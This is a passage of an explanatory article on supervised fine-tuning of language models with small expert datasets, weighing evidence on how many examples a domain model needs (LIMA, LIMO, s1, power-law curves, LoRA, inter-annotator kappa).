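# Supervised fine-tuning with small expert datasets: how many examples a domain model needs and where they can come from

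## What supervised fine-tuning does with an expert's examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an already trained language model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Organisations use it when a general model does a specialised job, such as assigning billing codes to medical records or finding troublesome clauses in a contract, passably but not well enough. The experts who know what a good answer looks like are usually few and busy, so before asking for their time, an organisation needs some idea of how many examples the training will take and whether other people or another model could supply them.

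The same expert hours could also go into prompting, retrieval or reinforcement learning. Prompting puts instructions, perhaps with a few examples, into the model's input and leaves its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Retrieval finds documents relevant to each question and adds them to the input. Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, Andrew Ng guesses that perhaps 75% of teams using fine-tuning could get good results with prompting or other simple methods, and says he knows of no better way than fine-tuning for the other 25%. This is one practitioner's impression, but it is a good reason to try prompting first.

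### From a lawyer's label to a change in the model

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) released 510 commercial contracts in which law students, checked by experienced lawyers, had marked 13,101 clauses in 41 categories. One category, anti-assignment, covers clauses that require a party to get consent or give notice before transferring the contract to someone else. A lawyer can immediately put a clause such as "Neither party may transfer its rights under this Agreement without the other's written consent" in that category. As training data, the lawyer's decision becomes a pair in which the input, x, is the clause with an instruction to name its category, and the output, y, is "anti-assignment".

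A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training starts by measuring how improbable the lawyer's answer was under the model. That measure is the loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the negative sum of the log probabilities of the output tokens, each given the input and the output tokens before it. Suppose "anti-assignment" splits into three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. An optimiser works out which direction to move each trainable weight to reduce the loss, then moves it a small step that way. After many steps the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99, and the loss 0.07.

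The sum normally leaves out the input's tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the clause itself. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, a survey by Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024), notes an exception that matters for small sets of labels. When outputs are short, giving the input tokens a small weight in the loss (0.01 to 0.1) helps against memorisation. The lawyer's reasons aren't part of the calculation either, so whatever the model learns about why a clause belongs in a category has to come from the pattern across many clauses.

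Training usually makes several passes, called epochs, over the examples. A large model can push the loss on a small dataset close to zero by memorising it, while getting no better at clauses it has never seen. This is called overfitting, and it doesn't show up in the training loss. Developers can detect it by setting aside some of the experts' examples before training and scoring the model on those. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service now closed to new users, advises setting up this evaluation before anything else. The service saves a copy of the model after each pass, so users can return to an earlier copy if later ones have only memorised the examples. Strictly, two held-out sets are necessary, a validation set for choosing when to stop and a test set for the final score. Clauses from one contract should all go into the same set because they share wording.

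The test set also takes expert time, and a small one gives imprecise scores. A model that gets 40 of 50 test clauses right scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A test set of that size could not reliably detect an improvement from 75% to 80%.

The best number of passes over the examples is less settled than most guides suggest. Szep and colleagues report that two or three often suffice, and that up to 20 or 25 can help with extremely little data if training stops once the validation score starts to worsen. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports that validation loss started to worsen after about two passes on four customer datasets at the company Baseten. With more passes, the answers did not improve and the models became worse at following general instructions. *Data Repetition Beats Data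 Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. With the same number of weight updates, 128 passes over 400 long worked solutions beat a single pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points on hard mathematics and science questions, even though validation loss kept rising.

Part of the explanation is that the single-pass models finished only 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Much of what the models learned from repetition was how to finish a long solution. A model that only has to output a three-token contract label doesn't have this problem, so the cautious advice probably fits that task better.

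### Training a small part of the model

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a full-size copy of the model for each task. In *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the original weights and training a small correction that is added to them. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, and LoRA replaces a d × k matrix W with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. For GPT-3, the trainable share could be as small as 0.01%.

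The saving comes with little loss of quality. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, LoRA recovered a median 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning matched or beat it in all 72 comparisons. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the two methods perform equally on small and medium datasets, and that LoRA falls behind only when the data exceed what the adapter can store. It also reports that LoRA learns as much from each example as full fine-tuning does, so choosing LoRA hardly changes how many examples the experts have to write.

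### A format, a fact or a judgement

The number of examples needed depends on what they have to teach. Format and style are the easiest. A model can learn from a few dozen pairs to reply with a category name and no preamble. Ng's team fine-tuned a model to sound like Ng, whose verbal habits were too numerous to list in a prompt. According to one influential view, fine-tuning teaches little besides format and style because the substance comes from pre-training, so about a thousand curated examples are enough.

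SFT is worst at teaching facts. An expert's answer may depend on something the model has never seen, such as a firm's unpublished policy on assignment to competitors. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted training questions by whether the model already knew the answer. Models learned the unknown ones substantially more slowly, and the more of them they learned, the more often they made up answers to other questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes the sorting method, in which the model is asked each question several times, with different sample questions in front of it each time. A fact counts as highly known if every answer is right, and as unknown if none is. An organisation could sort its own examples this way. For unknown facts, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) recommends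 retrieval or continued pre-training (more training on plain text from the field), since SFT datasets are too small to teach new facts reliably. Ng also recommends retrieval.

The reason to involve a professional is their judgement. Suppose a clause lets either party assign the contract to an affiliate, on notice, unless the affiliate competes with the other party. A practised lawyer will quickly decide whether to flag it but may struggle to state the rule. Some of this knowledge can be written down, but Hendrycks and colleagues wrote over 100 pages of labelling rules for CUAD and still gave each law student 70 to 100 hours of training.

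*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a paper from the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that the firm's investors found sorting financial documents trivial but struggled to explain how they decided. Leading models averaged about 50% accuracy when given only a bare statement of each task. Instructions written by the experts raised them to the mid-70s, with the best model at 78.2%, but a model trained on expert-checked labels reached 84.7%. Most of the improvement over the bare statement therefore came from the instructions. The training used reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence about what labels contain and only indirect evidence about SFT.

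In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a field's judgement can't be put into words. They used two models to predict real decisions about texts, such as which patents examiners granted and which stories readers voted up. One model received only scores on criteria that a program could check or a sentence could state. The other also received the text and was trained directly on the outcomes. For popular short stories, the criteria-only model ranked a favoured story above an unfavoured one 66.5% of the time, and the full model did so 79.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria captured 16.5 of the full model's 29.2 points above chance, or 57%. In law the share was at least 85%.

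That figure is a reason for a law firm to hesitate before commissioning labels, though none of the legal tasks was contract review. They involved patents, comments on regulations and votes on answers to legal questions. The training sets were also large, with 96,000 upvoted stories in the example above. An unspoken component exists and a model can learn part of it, but these experiments do not show that a few hundred examples would be enough to do so.

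Even when experts cannot explain a judgement, fine-tuning is not always necessary. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave a model conversations in which expert mathematics tutors had responded to pupils' mistakes, and asked it to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. This method needed the experts' examples but did not train a model on them. Both a language model and novice human tutors responded better with those steps than with guidance drawn from interviews with experts.

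### Labels, demonstrations and checkable answers

An expert can supply labels or demonstrations. A label is a short judgement, such as a category or a score. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used single-token labels. The input was a research idea, the output was a token for the tier of journal that had published it, and the loss covered only that token. A demonstration is a full output, such as a memo or a diagnosis with reasons. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes the same loss for expert solutions to physics problems, where it covers every token of the working.

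The difference matters because the standard loss weights every output token equally. In a 600-token memo whose conclusion takes three tokens, 99.5% of the terms in the loss come from the reasoning and wording. This is useful if the model reasons badly or writes in the wrong style. If only its verdicts are wrong, the lawyer could have labelled many clauses in the time it took to write the memo.

Tasks also differ in whether a program can check the answer. A program can compare a contract's effective date with the right one, just as it can run code against tests. Hendrycks and colleagues separate "contract analysis", which means finding clauses and saying what they provide, from "counseling", which means advising a client on risk given its business and priorities. No program can grade counseling, so an expert has to judge the model's answers as well as write the examples. Both kinds of task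 can occur within one subject, even mathematics. Spangher and colleagues found that automatic correctness checks barely predicted which answers askers accepted on a mathematics question site, while criteria about clear and complete argument predicted this noticeably better.

### The learning curve and kappa

One can test whether more examples would help by training separately on 50, 100, 200 and 400 of them and scoring each model on the same test set. The plot of score against number of examples is called the learning curve. (Engineers also use the term for a plot of loss against training steps, which doesn't show the effect of adding examples.) Szep and colleagues cite work on translation and summarisation in which results followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the removable error. If each doubling removes a fifth, going from 50 examples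 to 400 removes about half, and halving the remainder takes 3,200 examples in total. O'Neill and colleagues found that tripling the examples lowered validation loss in every experiment, but the size of the drop depended mostly on the dataset, so a curve from another firm's task is a poor guide to one's own.

All of this presumes that the experts agree on the right answer. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

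κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators judged whether 70 quotations supported the clinical claims attached to them. The first chose "fully" 34 times, "partially" 28 times and "neither" 8 times, and the second chose them 36, 27 and 7 times. They agreed on 64 items, or 91.4%. Two people choosing at random with those frequencies would agree, on average, on (34×36 + 28×27 + 8×7) / 70², or 41.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.914 − 0.416) / (1 − 0.416), or about 0.85. This counts as almost perfect agreement on the conventional scale, which *LAMUS* (2026) reproduces for its own legal dataset.

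The correction for chance matters most when one answer is rare, as troublesome clauses are. If two lawyers each flag 5 clauses out of 100 and have only one in common, they agree on 92 of the 100. Chance alone would give 90.5, so kappa is 0.16.

Real professional judgement can be that inconsistent. Gong and colleagues cite an average Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two raters) of 0.17 for peer reviewers across 48 studies. SFT on such labels teaches the model to reproduce the disagreement. If seven lawyers in ten would flag a clause, the loss is lowest when the model gives "flag" a probability of 0.7, and more labels from the same lawyers only make that estimate steadier. The estimate may still be useful. Gong and colleagues trained models on decades of journals' decisions, which pool thousands of conflicting opinions, and the models predicted a paper's tier well above chance in all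 eight fields tested.

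## The view that about a thousand curated examples are enough

A large model's pre-training text includes statutes, textbooks and court opinions, as well as many careless forum posts on the same subjects. Asked about a contract clause, the model could answer in the manner of any of them. If so, fine-tuning only has to show the model which of these answers people want, rather than teach it law, and a few good examples can do that. The number of examples needed would then depend on how hard it is to show the right behaviour, and hardly at all on how hard the task is. If a thousand are enough and each takes an expert 15 minutes, the whole training set takes 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work.

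### From 80 answers to 1,000

An early result of this kind came from OpenAI. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3 on 80 questions with handwritten answers of 40 to 340 words. They wanted the models to treat sensitive subjects, such as violence, health and discrimination, according to positions written beforehand. Human raters who did not know which model wrote each answer found the fine-tuned models closer to those positions, with the greatest improvement in the largest models. A control model trained on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia reduced toxic language much less, so good prose alone does not explain the effect.

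Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the 80 training examples. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the model was extrapolating from similar text in its pre-training data. The argument that about a thousand examples are enough rests mostly on the same idea.

The two researchers chose the size of the set after trial runs in which punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. These are largely matters of form, so the trials don't show that 60 examples can teach a professional judgement. One researcher wrote the first answers herself, and the model's output was as substandard as her samples. The pair then hired a professional writer.

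Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model trained only to predict text, on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were as varied as possible, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

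Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading systems of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than the one from GPT-4 in 43% of cases, Claude in 46%, Bard in 58% and OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which was trained from the same base model on 52 times as many examples, all machine-written. Zhou and colleagues graded 50 answers themselves and rated half as excellent and six as failures.

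Lay judges comparing answers to everyday requests still preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of the comparisons. People without legal training can pick the better party invitation, but they can't always tell which of two readings of an indemnity clause is right.

Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis came from even smaller sets of examples. The 1,000 examples included no conversations, and in ten test chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After training with 30 added dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%. Six examples with structured layouts were enough for it to produce a marketing plan with the requested headings, although no training example was a marketing plan. The 30 dialogues more plausibly brought out an existing ability to converse than taught the model a new one.

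### Quantity, quality and diversity

Zhou and colleagues compared training sets on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, which was more stable with at least 2,000 examples than with 1,000. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions also produced better results than wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something, though the two sources differ in other ways too. Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples made no noticeable difference.

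People usually cite the last result for the claim that more data doesn't help. It depends on a grading scale whose top two grades differ in layout. A very helpful but poorly organised answer gets a 5, and one that is easy to follow, for example with headings or bullet points, gets a 6. A model that had learned the format would score well, and its score would then stop rising whether or not its answers were becoming more accurate.

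In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) filtered Alpaca, a set of 52,002 model-generated training pairs, many of them wrong or irrelevant. ChatGPT rated each pair for accuracy from 0 to 5, and Chen and colleagues kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. With the same training procedure, the filtered set produced a better model than the full set on four collections of test prompts, as judged by GPT-4. Human judges also preferred the filtered model, choosing it on 63 of 160 prompts and the original on 33, with 64 ties. A model trained on 9,000 random pairs did worse than the one trained on the filtered set. Filtering Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, down to 2,996 examples also produced a better model than the full set.

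So poor examples do harm, and an organisation should be willing to discard some of its data. But larger sets of good examples still worked better. When Chen and colleagues trained on 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 of the good examples, the set of 9,000 gave the best results on every test collection, and it took about 6,000 to match the unfiltered 52,000. The full set also kept an advantage of about two percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, in both model sizes.

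The filter removed 88% of the programming examples, compared with 82% of examples overall, and programming was among the skills on which the filtered model showed no advantage. A general-purpose filter could likewise remove a disproportionate share of a firm's rarest and most technical cases, so it makes sense to count what remains in each category before training.

### Hard mathematics from 817 solutions

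The hypothesis is more likely to hold for conversation, because so much of conversation is style. In early 2025 two groups reported that small sets also worked for competition mathematics. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which already had general instruction training, and used long worked solutions that included checks and corrections.

In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues selected 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, mainly by discarding those that existing models could solve too easily. People and reasoning models supplied the solutions, and the researchers kept those that were well organised and included checks of their own steps. The fine-tuned model scored 57.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), up from 16.5%, and 94.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, up from 79.4%. It scored 44.6% on the newer AIME 2025, according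 to the project's code repository (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025).

Ye and colleagues also trained the same model on two much larger sets. The model averaged 49.9% over ten tests before any fine-tuning and 72.8% after training on the 817 examples, but 32.3% after training on 100,000 examples from a collection called NuminaMath. The comparison with OpenThoughts is more informative because that set improved the model. After training on its 114,000 solutions, which came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the model averaged 58.3% over the ten tests, but on AIME 2024 it scored 50.2%, only about two questions behind the version trained on the 817.

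The content of the small set mattered a good deal. Training on the best-written solutions to the same 500 problems gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the least detailed ones. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions, replacing 500 easy problems with 500 past AIME problems added 16 points.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested selection more directly, because they could compare their selected examples with the full pool. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a reasoned solution to each. They removed badly formatted items and every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then drew 1,000 from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long solutions. The table compares this set with the alternatives. GPQA Diamond is a test of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

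| Training set | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8 | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 11 | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 8 | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 selected for quality, difficulty and diversity | 15 | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Full pool of about 59,000 | 16 | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the selected thousand examples took 7 hours of GPU time instead of 394 for the full pool, and the model did about as well on AIME. But AIME has only 30 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from 13 points in favour of the thousand to 20 points in favour of the pool. The advantage over a random thousand also depends on the test. On MATH500, the selected examples raised the score by 9 points and the random ones by 6.6.

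Only 53.6% of the solutions in the selected set reached the right answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning, which fits their explanation that fine-tuning activates an ability the model already has. This limits what someone hiring experts can conclude from the result, because a model can learn to reason at length from wrong solutions, but a lawyer's label is useful only if it is correct.

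A thousand examples also fell short of the best result from fine-tuning alone. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 solutions scored 72.6% on the same AIME, while s1 scored 50%, or 56.7% when the researchers forced it to keep reasoning for longer. One would expect a gap like this if the rival view is right and performance follows a power law in the number of examples.

The number 1,000 is also arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues fixed it in advance and did not look for the smallest set that would work. Kopiczko and colleagues found that training on 400 solutions repeated many times worked better than training on 51,200 seen once. They concluded that the best size depends on the data and the model, and that nobody yet has a principled way to choose it beforehand.

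### Task complexity

"Knowledge" and "format" are vague words, and people on both sides have read the hypothesis in ways that suit them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that achieves that score:

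C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The shortest program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a calculation. If the program can use a pre-trained model with weights θ, and the model doesn't count toward the program's length, the shortest program has length C(T, δ | θ). The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many tasks the first length is large and the second is small.

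No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs in three ways and measured their lengths. One kind contains a prompt, another contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them, and the third contains the weights of a small adapter such as LoRA. Each measured length is an upper limit, since a shorter program might exist. The experiments measure only the length with a model, because the length without one is too hard to estimate.

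On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the three pre-trained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. That count includes the Python script, which takes 3,704 bits in the prompting programs and 2,832 in those that fine-tune on examples, so at most about 1,500 bits were left for the prompt or examples. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did not improve substantially on that.

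Other combinations needed far more. The smallest model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't think this refutes their view, because their definition includes a target score, and a short program can be enough for a good score even if the best possible score takes a very long one. This is a fair reply to critics who point out that performance keeps rising with more data, but it is little help to a firm buying expert examples if the firm needs 95% accuracy and a short program reaches only 72%.

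### Bits are not hours

A program only a few hundred bytes long may still take a lot of work to produce, because its length doesn't measure the number of examples or the time needed to write them. The length includes only the finished program, not the search for it. The adapters, for instance, were trained on all 395,000 mathematics examples, but those examples didn't add to their length.

The number of bits in an example also has little to do with how long the example took to produce. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress training text with the model itself, so the compressed length in bits is the model's loss converted to base 2. The "anti-assignment" label from the earlier example, with its loss of 1.02, comes to about 1.5 bits whether the lawyer chose it at a glance or after a morning of reading the contract. The wikiHow articles in LIMA's training set averaged about 1,800 tokens, and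 Zhou and colleagues only had to download them. They wrote other answers themselves, and they name the mental effort this took as the main limitation of their approach.

Counting bits still gives a minimum number of labels. A yes-or-no label on a randomly chosen clause supplies at most one bit about the rule a lawyer is following, so the minimum depends on how far pre-training has narrowed the possible rules. If 2³⁰⁰ rules remain equally plausible, no method can reliably identify the right one from fewer than about 300 such labels, and more are needed if the labels disagree with one another. If only a thousand rules remain, the minimum is ten.

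### A model that already covers the field

Ye and colleagues tested this dependence by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design with less mathematics and code in its pre-training, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 with random weights scored no higher than 1.1% on GSM8K with any program they tried, while the pre-trained version reached 67.6%.

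A thousand examples seem most likely to be enough where the field's knowledge is public and the model has seen plenty of it, as with school mathematics or well-known areas of law, and least likely for a firm's private policies or a threshold that its senior staff apply but have never written down. Chat and competition mathematics are both favourable cases, so finding out how far the view extends will require results from professional fields.

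## The view that skill in a domain keeps growing with more examples

Few people dispute that a small set of examples can teach a model what an answer should look like, but some argue that getting the answer right takes many more. On this view, a lawyer who has labelled a thousand clauses can still improve the model by labelling another thousand. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested this by scoring models on tasks with right answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had mostly asked which answers people preferred.

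### Format levels off before reasoning

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples, with a lower maximum where a dataset was smaller. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K again), programming, following instructions with checkable constraints, and answering questions that need two facts in sequence, such as what government post a certain film's lead actress held. Scores on all four kept rising with more examples. The trend in mathematics was similar on a newer set of problems, so the models had probably not just memorised the test questions in pre-training.

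To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort Llama 3's wrong answers by cause. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. Someone who skims the output after 100 examples will therefore see well-formatted answers and may conclude too early that the model has learned the task.

A further experiment suggests that some of what the examples taught was a skill. The researchers wrote two-step questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's pre-training, and put a description of the relevant event in each prompt. The base model answered 34% correctly, compared with 48% after training on LIMA's thousand general examples and 71% after training on two-step questions about other subjects. Learning to answer questions in general seems to account for about 14 points of the 37-point gain, and practice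 at this kind of question for the rest.

### The same budget spent two ways

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B trained on 1,000 LIMA examples with the same model trained on 1,000 examples of the task it would be tested on. On grade-school mathematics, the LIMA-trained model scored 14.7% and the task-trained model scored 46.5%. On the two-step questions, the scores were 21% and 36%.

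GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper. In mathematics it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the task copy's 0.24% of the time. The LIMA copy had learned to write like a chat assistant, while GSM8K's training answers are short chains of sub-questions and sums. A firm that picked the model whose answers looked better would get the one that answers six in seven problems wrong. On the two-step questions, though, preference and accuracy agreed, and GPT-4o chose the task copy by 57% to 20%.

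This comparison shows that the training examples need to be examples of the task. It doesn't show that a thousand examples are too few, since both copies had a thousand. Whether more would help depends on the learning curve.

### The power law in numbers

For each model and task, Raghavendra and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

P = a · D^(1/b)

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants. Doubling D multiplies the score by 2^(1/b), so a large b means a flat curve. With b = 10 the factor is about 1.07, and a model scoring 50% would rise to about 53.6%. The fitted values run from 4.97 to 23.43.

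| Task and model | b | Rise in score from doubling the examples | Examples needed for a score one-tenth higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | 4.97 | 15% | 1.6 times as many |
| Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 7.66 | 9% | 2.1 times as many |
| Two-step questions, Llama 3 8B | 7.77 | 9% | 2.1 times as many |
| Constrained instructions, Llama 3 8B | 11.90 | 6% | 3.1 times as many |
| Programming, Llama 3 8B | 23.43 | 3% | 9.3 times as many |

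For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47. The curve gives 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 (close to the measured 46.5%) and 62% at 7,500, the size of the whole training set. Its slope is P / (bD), and because D grows much faster than P, each new example adds less than the one before. Another 100 examples add 3.4 points to a model trained on 100, 0.6 points to one trained on 1,000, and 0.15 points to one trained on 5,000. At 15 minutes per example, each set of 100 takes an expert 25 hours.

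One likely reason is that new examples increasingly repeat what the model has already learned from earlier ones. If an unusual clause appears in one contract in 500, a lawyer who labels randomly chosen contracts will have to label 500, on average, to find each new instance of it.

The formula can't hold indefinitely, because for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics it passes 100% at about 30,000 examples. Each curve is also fitted to only a handful of training sizes, too few to tell a power law from an alternative such as a logarithm. The formula summarises the measured range well enough but is a poor basis for predicting results with ten times the data.

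Nath and Hendryx work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, and Raghavendra did the research there. Scale AI benefits if customers believe that more data keeps helping, so it matters whether researchers elsewhere get the same result.

### Larger models, better sources and other methods

At Google, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, found a similar pattern in translation and summarisation. They measured loss instead of accuracy, for models of 1 to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

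L = A / (N^α · D^β) + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of examples, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. For full fine-tuning on English–German translation, α is 0.52 and β is 0.15. Doubling the examples then removes 10% of the removable loss, and doubling the size of the model removes 30%. Matching the larger model with data alone would take 11 times as many examples. On their other two tasks it would take five to seven times as many.

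The curves from Raghavendra and colleagues support the same conclusion. On mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would score about 53% after 100 examples, and the 8-billion-parameter version would need about 2,500 to match that score. An organisation short of expert time should therefore try a larger model, if it can afford to run one, before commissioning more examples.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding data helped less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. They suggest LoRA or a similar method for a few thousand examples and full fine-tuning for millions, but the switching point varied too much between tasks to give a rule. Their smallest training set had 8,000 examples, so the results are weak evidence about training on a few hundred.

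O'Neill and colleagues found that tripling the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 cut validation loss by about 20% on a leasing task and 8% on a security task. The reductions were nearly the same for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which is roughly what a formula that multiplies N and D predicts. It is less clear whether the answers also improved, because the researchers scored the larger runs on only 50 task examples each.

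More examples help only if they come from a good enough source. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 passes on mathematics solutions written by another model. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, increasing their number from 400 to 1,600 raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. When a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote them, the same increase raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 20.8%.

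A change in the training method can also shift the curve. In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) added a term to the loss that keeps a blurred version of the model's predictions close to what they were before fine-tuning. This reduces overfitting on small sets. The method beat standard SFT on five of six reasoning tests but made training about 10% slower.

### Starting from a model that is already tuned

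Raghavendra and colleagues chose base models because instruction-tuned ones had probably already been trained on these tasks. A firm today would normally start from a tuned model, which would already have part of the improvement shown in the 2024 curve.

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the tuned model that LIMO and s1 also started from, on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They left out GSM8K because most reasoning models already had top scores on it, and tested on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, which they divided by difficulty. The last column also includes four easy questions and four extremely hard ones.

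| Training examples | Medium (10 questions) | Hard (12 questions) | All 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 92.5% | 38.5% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 91.3% | 47.9% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 49.0% | 63.8% |

The results on medium questions support stopping at 1,000 examples, but those on hard questions support continuing to about 10,000. The division into medium and hard is partly circular, because Sun and colleagues classed a question as medium if models trained on about a thousand examples could usually solve it. This circularity doesn't explain why the score on hard questions nearly doubled between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, though the exact figures are uncertain with only 12 questions. More data didn't help on the four extremely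 hard questions.

After 1,000 examples, the model solved 87% of the questions at least once in 32 attempts. Further examples mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. This supports Zhou and colleagues' belief that the ability comes from pre-training, but the extra examples still matter because a client who asks for advice usually gets only one answer.

Sun and colleagues got a larger gain from using more examples than from choosing them carefully. When they picked about 1,000 examples that resembled the hard test questions, the score on those questions rose from 28.4% to about 33%. With 2,000 random examples, it rose to 38.5%.

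Results on specialised tasks vary even more. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, with up to 5,000 random examples of each. Some tasks improved sharply with 50 examples. Others barely improved until the set was much larger, then improved quickly. Performance tended to level off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. There were exceptions outside the 30 tasks. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, the model was still below 75% of human performance after 10,000 examples.

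More examples can also make a model worse. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), Llama 3 models improved as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then often declined. At 1,920 examples, the result depended heavily on how well the models had already learned the material before fine-tuning. SFT is least suited to teaching unfamiliar facts, so this is a weak objection to collecting more examples of a judgement.

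### Preference, correctness and what counts as enough

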